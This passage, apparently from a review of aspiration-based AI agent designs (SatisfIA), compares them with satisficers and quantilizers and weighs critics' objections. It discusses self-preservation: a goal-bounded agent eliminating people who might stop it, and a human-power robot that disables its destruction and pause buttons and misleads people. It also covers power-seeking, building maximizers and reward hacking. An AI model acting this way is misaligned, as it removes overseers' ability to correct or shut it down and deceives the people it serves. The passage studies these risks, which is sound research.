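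Dangers that the scores don't measure are the harder problem, and they are the reason the agent chooses at random. Dima and colleagues argue that "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". This is plausible when harm requires an unusual action, such as a precisely engineered exploit, but much less so when most available actions are harmful, as they are for an agent driving a car. Random choice prevents the agent from always taking the one action that exploits a gap in the scores. But if half of the candidate actions share a danger that the scores leave out, a softmin choice will pick one of those actions about half the time.

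The agent also puts its target before safety. The scores only affect which under-achieving and over-achieving actions it picks, so if every over-achieving action is dangerous, it still has to consider one of them. Heitzig notes that the agent tends to have fewer options towards the end of an episode, when perhaps only one action, or none, can make up exactly for earlier deviations. The harvesting agent that rested for four days has to pick six apples on each of the last two, however that action scores. A designer could let the agent abandon its target when all the remaining options look too risky, but then the agent would no longer be guaranteed to meet the target.

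### Tests of the criteria

The project's call for volunteers, *SatisfIA*, proposed testing its agents in simulations to gather numerical evidence about safety. The simulations would use the AI safety gridworlds, a collection of small grid-based environments that includes DeepMind's box puzzle. Heitzig's post also announced a follow-up that would introduce simple environments for testing the criteria. The index of the series, the SatisfIA project's *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs [Aspiration-based designs]*, lists five posts but not the follow-up.

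The team wrote code for many of the criteria. The SatisfIA project's *webppl-agents-satisfia* contains an agent for gridworlds whose combined score can include the variance of the Total, a version of SEA, disordering potential (under the name "messing potential"), the randomness of the agent's own behaviour, and divergence from a reference policy. Users can set the weight of each, add their own scores or mix in random noise. The documentation explains how to run the agent but gives no results. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024) archives the Python programs for the work of Dima and colleagues, and its accompanying description covers only the software.

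The published experiments don't compare safety criteria for choosing among acceptable actions. Dima and colleagues simulate the search for reference policies and show a single run in a five-by-five grid, where each square has random values for two metrics. Over the agent's ten moves, its target region shrinks smoothly to a point inside the original region, which illustrates how the targets work. Dumas's experiments tested only whether learning agents could hit a target.

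None of these publications reports whether any of the criteria makes an agent safer. Researchers could run a simple first test with DeepMind's puzzle by asking agents to reach the goal with a probability of 95%, giving each agent a different criterion, and counting how often the box ends up in the corner. They could compare these agents with a maximizer and with an agent that picks acceptable actions purely at random.

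## How the design differs from satisficers and quantilizers, and what critics object

An agent that picks acceptable actions purely at random resembles two older alternatives to maximizing. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set level. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution of actions, ranked by expected value.

### Satisficers

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in 1955 to describe how people decide with limited time and information. They set an aspiration level, search until they find an option that reaches it, and stop. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), satisficing is more than a way to approximate optimizing with less effort. A foraging animal, for example, needs only enough energy to survive the night. Satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the probabilities of all outcomes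 are known, but it can do very well when they are not.

A satisficer may still maximize, because the best option always reaches the required level if any option does. A satisficer asked for at least two apples could walk to the market every time and buy two packs. SatisfIA's robot can't do this if its target is 2 to 3 apples, because it would average six apples per trip. It may still bring home six on some trips, since the target applies to the average.

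SatisfIA's agent can also start as a satisficer and stop being one as its target shrinks. Dima and colleagues describe a target whose upper end is the highest feasible value, such as "at least 2.5 apples", which for the shopping robot means 2.5 to 6. If the robot ends up on the bus, whose feasibility interval is 2 to 4, the target is too wide to fit, so the robot shrinks it to 2 to 4. At the market, where 3 to 6 apples are feasible, it keeps this width of two apples and moves the target to the middle, which gives 3.5 to 5.5. It can then no longer buy two packs for certain, even though the original target allowed six apples.

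### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents them as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to perform it. A 10% quantilizer then picks at random from the top 10% of that distribution, ranked by expected utility. The ranking makes it more useful than an imitation of a human, and the base distribution steers it away from bizarre strategies, such as reducing cancer deaths by spreading another terminal illness.

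Taylor's design has a guarantee that SatisfIA's lacks. Write γ(a) for the base probability of action a, and q for the fraction that the quantilizer draws from. It picks each action with probability at most γ(a)/q. So if c(a) is the harm an action does, and no action has negative harm, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm under γ / q

The designers do not need to know c. If people doing a job cause a disaster once in 100,000 attempts, a 10% quantilizer will do so at most once in 10,000 attempts, and a 1% quantilizer at most once in 1,000. SatisfIA guarantees only that the agent's evaluation metrics meet their targets. It relies on random choice and safety scores to protect against harms that nobody measured.

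The bound is useful only if the base distribution is reasonably safe, and it weakens when the agent quantilizes many decisions separately. Each decision can multiply the probability of an action by 1/q, so a harmful sequence of ten actions could be ten billion times as likely under a 10% quantilizer as under γ. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Drawing an entire plan at once keeps the factor at ten, but there are usually too many plans to search. This is Heitzig's first objection to choosing plans at random. It applies to naive searches, but a polynomial-time algorithm exists for a version of quantilization in finite Markov decision processes. The second objection, that unsafe plans may not be rare, is strongest when every plan is equally likely. Taylor's human base distribution addresses it if people rarely do the dangerous thing.

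Dima and colleagues explain that quantilization is not a special case of their algorithm, because a quantilizer gives every feasible expected Total above some threshold a positive probability, whereas shrinking can exclude the highest ones. With a single metric, the robot on the bus could imitate a quantilizer by stretching its target range of 2–4 apples to 3–6 at the market, but this doesn't work with several metrics. A quantilizer also ranks actions on the assumption that more is better, which SatisfIA's agent does not assume about its metrics.

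### Conflicting goals

A commenter on the project's first post argued that the danger comes from conflicting goals, not from maximization. An agent with a limited goal, such as making a few trillion paperclips, may expect people to shut it down and decide that the surest way to reach its goal is to eliminate those people first.

*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) formalizes Herbert Simon's aspiration level as a utility of 1 for results above the level and 0 for all others. The expected value of this utility is the probability of success, so an agent that maximizes it would do anything to raise its chances from 99% to 99.9%. Heitzig proposes including in the aspiration a desired probability of success well below 100%. An agent with a target of 95% has no reason to remove people just to be more certain of success. But if people have a 30% chance of stopping it, it can't reach 95% unless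 it reduces their chance of stopping it.

Heitzig agrees that conflicting goals are a severe problem and describes aspirations as a possible ingredient of safety, not a complete plan. Heitzig thinks an agent should refuse an order for a trillion paperclips because filling it would probably interfere with other people's goals. For the most powerful systems, a human jury might have to approve each plan.

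This is a fair answer to the charge that the project overclaims, but it makes safety depend on the refusal. The published algorithms have no rule for refusing a feasible order. To write such a rule, the designers would need to tell the agent something about what other people want, which the project's generic safety criteria were supposed to make unnecessary. A jury avoids this problem, and targets could help the jury, since people can assess a plan for 150 ml of tea more easily than a plan for as much tea as possible.

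Fischer has suggested that soft optimization could help with inner alignment (getting a system to pursue the objective it was given) as well as outer alignment (choosing the right objective), but only for goals that can mostly be reached in acceptable ways without dangerous intermediate steps.

### Seeking power

Power is useful for many goals, so an agent might seek it whatever its task. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli proved that agents can have this tendency without being maximizers. Their theorem requires the agent's decision rule to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing the goal can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. Turner has shown that satisficers are retargetable if they choose at random among all plans above a threshold.

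The theorem also assumes that power gives access to more outcomes. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Only one of the four is satisfactory. If we shuffle the values among the outcomes, the satisfactory one requires staying on in three cases out of four. According to the theorem, most of the goals that such shuffling produces favour the options with more power.

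But developers do not choose goals by shuffling, so "most goals" in this sense may not include the ones that real agents have. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems do not support the claims about catastrophic risk that people base on them. Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, but proves that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The prediction that agents will seek power is more informative for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Tarsney's results assume an agent that maximizes expected utility, so they do not directly apply to SatisfIA's agents.

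Heitzig replies that the argument seems to count policies as if the agent chose among them uniformly at random, whereas SatisfIA's agent uses safety criteria. This reply is only partly right, because the theorem counts goals rather than policies and covers maximizers, which do not choose at random. Turner's results also cover agents that pick the plan whose expected utility is closest to a random number, which is much like aiming for a target.

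SatisfIA's basic algorithm has the same tendency in a small example. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 apples in some order, and the target is exactly 2. Whichever outcome follows shutdown, the other three span an interval that contains 2, so staying on always gets an action-aspiration of 2. Shutdown matches the target only if its outcome is worth 2 apples. In the other three cases, the algorithm has to give shutdown a probability of zero, because any chance of it would move the average away from 2. The safety scores can't change this, since the agent consults them only when it has a choice between suitable pairs of actions.

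Heitzig's reply is stronger when several actions can meet the target and one of the safety criteria measures power. Shuffling the values of the outcomes then does not necessarily redirect the agent towards power, because its choice depends on more than expected Totals. Disordering potential is only loosely related to power-seeking, but Heitzig has proposed more direct measures, such as an approximate count of the states the agent can reach. A household could also limit the probability that the agent resists shutdown, as one of several metrics. The agent would then have to refuse some orders because it could not carry them out within that limit.

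### Building or becoming a maximizer

A satisficer might build a maximizer, since maximizing is often an effective way to reach a threshold. MIRI argues that quantilizers may avoid this problem. If handing decisions to a maximizer has a low probability under the base distribution, the quantilizer is unlikely to do it, even if the maximizer would produce excellent results.

SatisfIA leaves this problem outside its scope but suggests in a footnote that the ban on maximizing might need another rule against causing others to maximize.

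An upper limit gives the agent some reason not to delegate to a maximizer. An agent that wants an expected 26 apples has no use for a machine that collects as many as possible. But it could start such a machine only some of the time, so that the expected total is still 26, or build one that maximizes the probability of getting exactly 26. Penalizing departures from a default policy could serve the same purpose as Taylor's base distribution, but with a softmin choice it would make building a maximizer unlikely rather than impossible.

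The agent might also become a maximizer itself. Some researchers argue that optimization tends to eliminate agents that do not maximize expected utility, because they can accept a series of choices that is sure to leave them worse off. Tarsney is sceptical of these arguments. He describes an expected utility maximizer as ranking the situations it could enter without regard to its own past choices, whereas the behaviour of SatisfIA's shopping robot at the market depends on how it got there. A hand-written decision algorithm should preserve this difference, unless the agent can rewrite its own code.

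### Hand-written rules and trained networks

The design requires a hand-written decision algorithm, which rules out today's leading AI systems because they are large trained neural networks. Users can give these systems a target in plain language, but no hand-written rule makes the network treat it as a target.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects on practical grounds that satisficers and quantilizers would perform significantly worse because they restrict an agent's planning in every situation. DeepMind therefore does not expect the safety benefit to justify using them. The objection also applies to SatisfIA's agents when users want the best possible result, such as the most effective drug. It is weaker for tasks where a certain amount is sufficient, such as fetching apples for a household that wants only 26.

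DeepMind's document also discusses methods that suit trained networks better. It reports that Farquhar and colleagues trained language-model agents without updates based on distant outcomes. This prevented some multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward over several actions. Developers can train agents this way without writing the decision rule by hand.

The learned estimates that Dima and colleagues suggest for large models would be a compromise, since the hand-written algorithm would still make the decisions. They report that preliminary experiments with a single metric look promising. If their conjecture about the search for reference policies is correct, this approach might need far fewer learning passes than an existing method for convex targets. That method appears to need up to on the order of 1/ε² passes to get the error below ε, or about 10,000 for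 an error of 0.01.

They also mention decision transformers, neural networks designed to produce a requested expected return. That requested return is perhaps the closest existing counterpart to an aspiration in a trained network, but decision transformers do not meet the requirement for a hand-written decision rule.

Recent research on satisficing has mostly used much simpler learning problems. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) builds on a rule that stops exploring once the agent finds an action above its aspiration level, and *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* uses the same rule. The rule scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by how far it is above or below that level. While every action falls short, the rarely tried ones have the smallest penalties, so the agent keeps exploring. Once an action exceeds the level, every further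 trial raises its score, so the agent sticks with it.

These agents accept any reward above the level, so they do not hold a quantity at a target. The tasks are versions of the slot-machine problem, so it remains unclear whether language-model agents could manage it over a long task. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) recommends satisficing as a standard for judging whether an agent has failed, but describes its use in decisions involving several agents as underexplored.

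### Softly maximizing human power

Heitzig and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, have since proposed a different kind of agent. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a robot that tries to increase people's ability to achieve their goals, without guessing what those goals are. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised measure of this ability from a list of axioms.

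For each goal a person might have, the robot estimates C, roughly the probability that the person will reach it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all possible goals

Someone who can choose among eight goals and reach any of them for certain has three bits of power. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives one bit of power, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in total gives none. When the robot combines the power of different people, it gives extra weight to those who have little. With the parameters of the 2025 version, if two people each have a choice between two options, no gain for one can make up for taking away the other's choice.

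In a small gridworld, a locked door separated a person from the rest of the grid. The robot did not know which square the person wanted to reach, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The theoretical analysis also found less desirable behaviour. The robot usually keeps its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, since its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If it considers itself very helpful, it may disable the pause button too. It might also mislead people about each other's behaviour when false beliefs would help them reach their goals. It might gain more power for itself than it gives to people. Heitzig and Potham call for thorough independent attempts to find flaws in the approach.

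These papers are in tension with the earlier ban on maximizing any function of the state of the world, because their measure of human power is such a function. The robot does not strictly maximize it, but is more likely to take an action the more long-term human power the action is expected to produce. Each additional bit of power multiplies the odds by 2^β, which is 32 in the gridworld experiment, where β = 5. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite because the measure may leave out important aspects of power, much the same worry that led SatisfIA to avoid maximizing.

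The robot technically obeys the ban on maximizing as long as β stays finite, but it abandons the central idea of meeting a target. However much power people already have, it still prefers to give them more. SatisfIA's softmin choice also favours some actions over others, but only among those that keep the agent on target, whereas this robot's whole objective is to favour higher scores.

Heitzig and Potham mention an option closer to the earlier work, in which the agent pursues another goal under a constraint on human power, such as not letting it fall below its initial level. They warn that there may be no plan that satisfies such a constraint, and they analyse only robots guided by the power measure alone. If the other goal were an aspiration, this version would fit the original ban.
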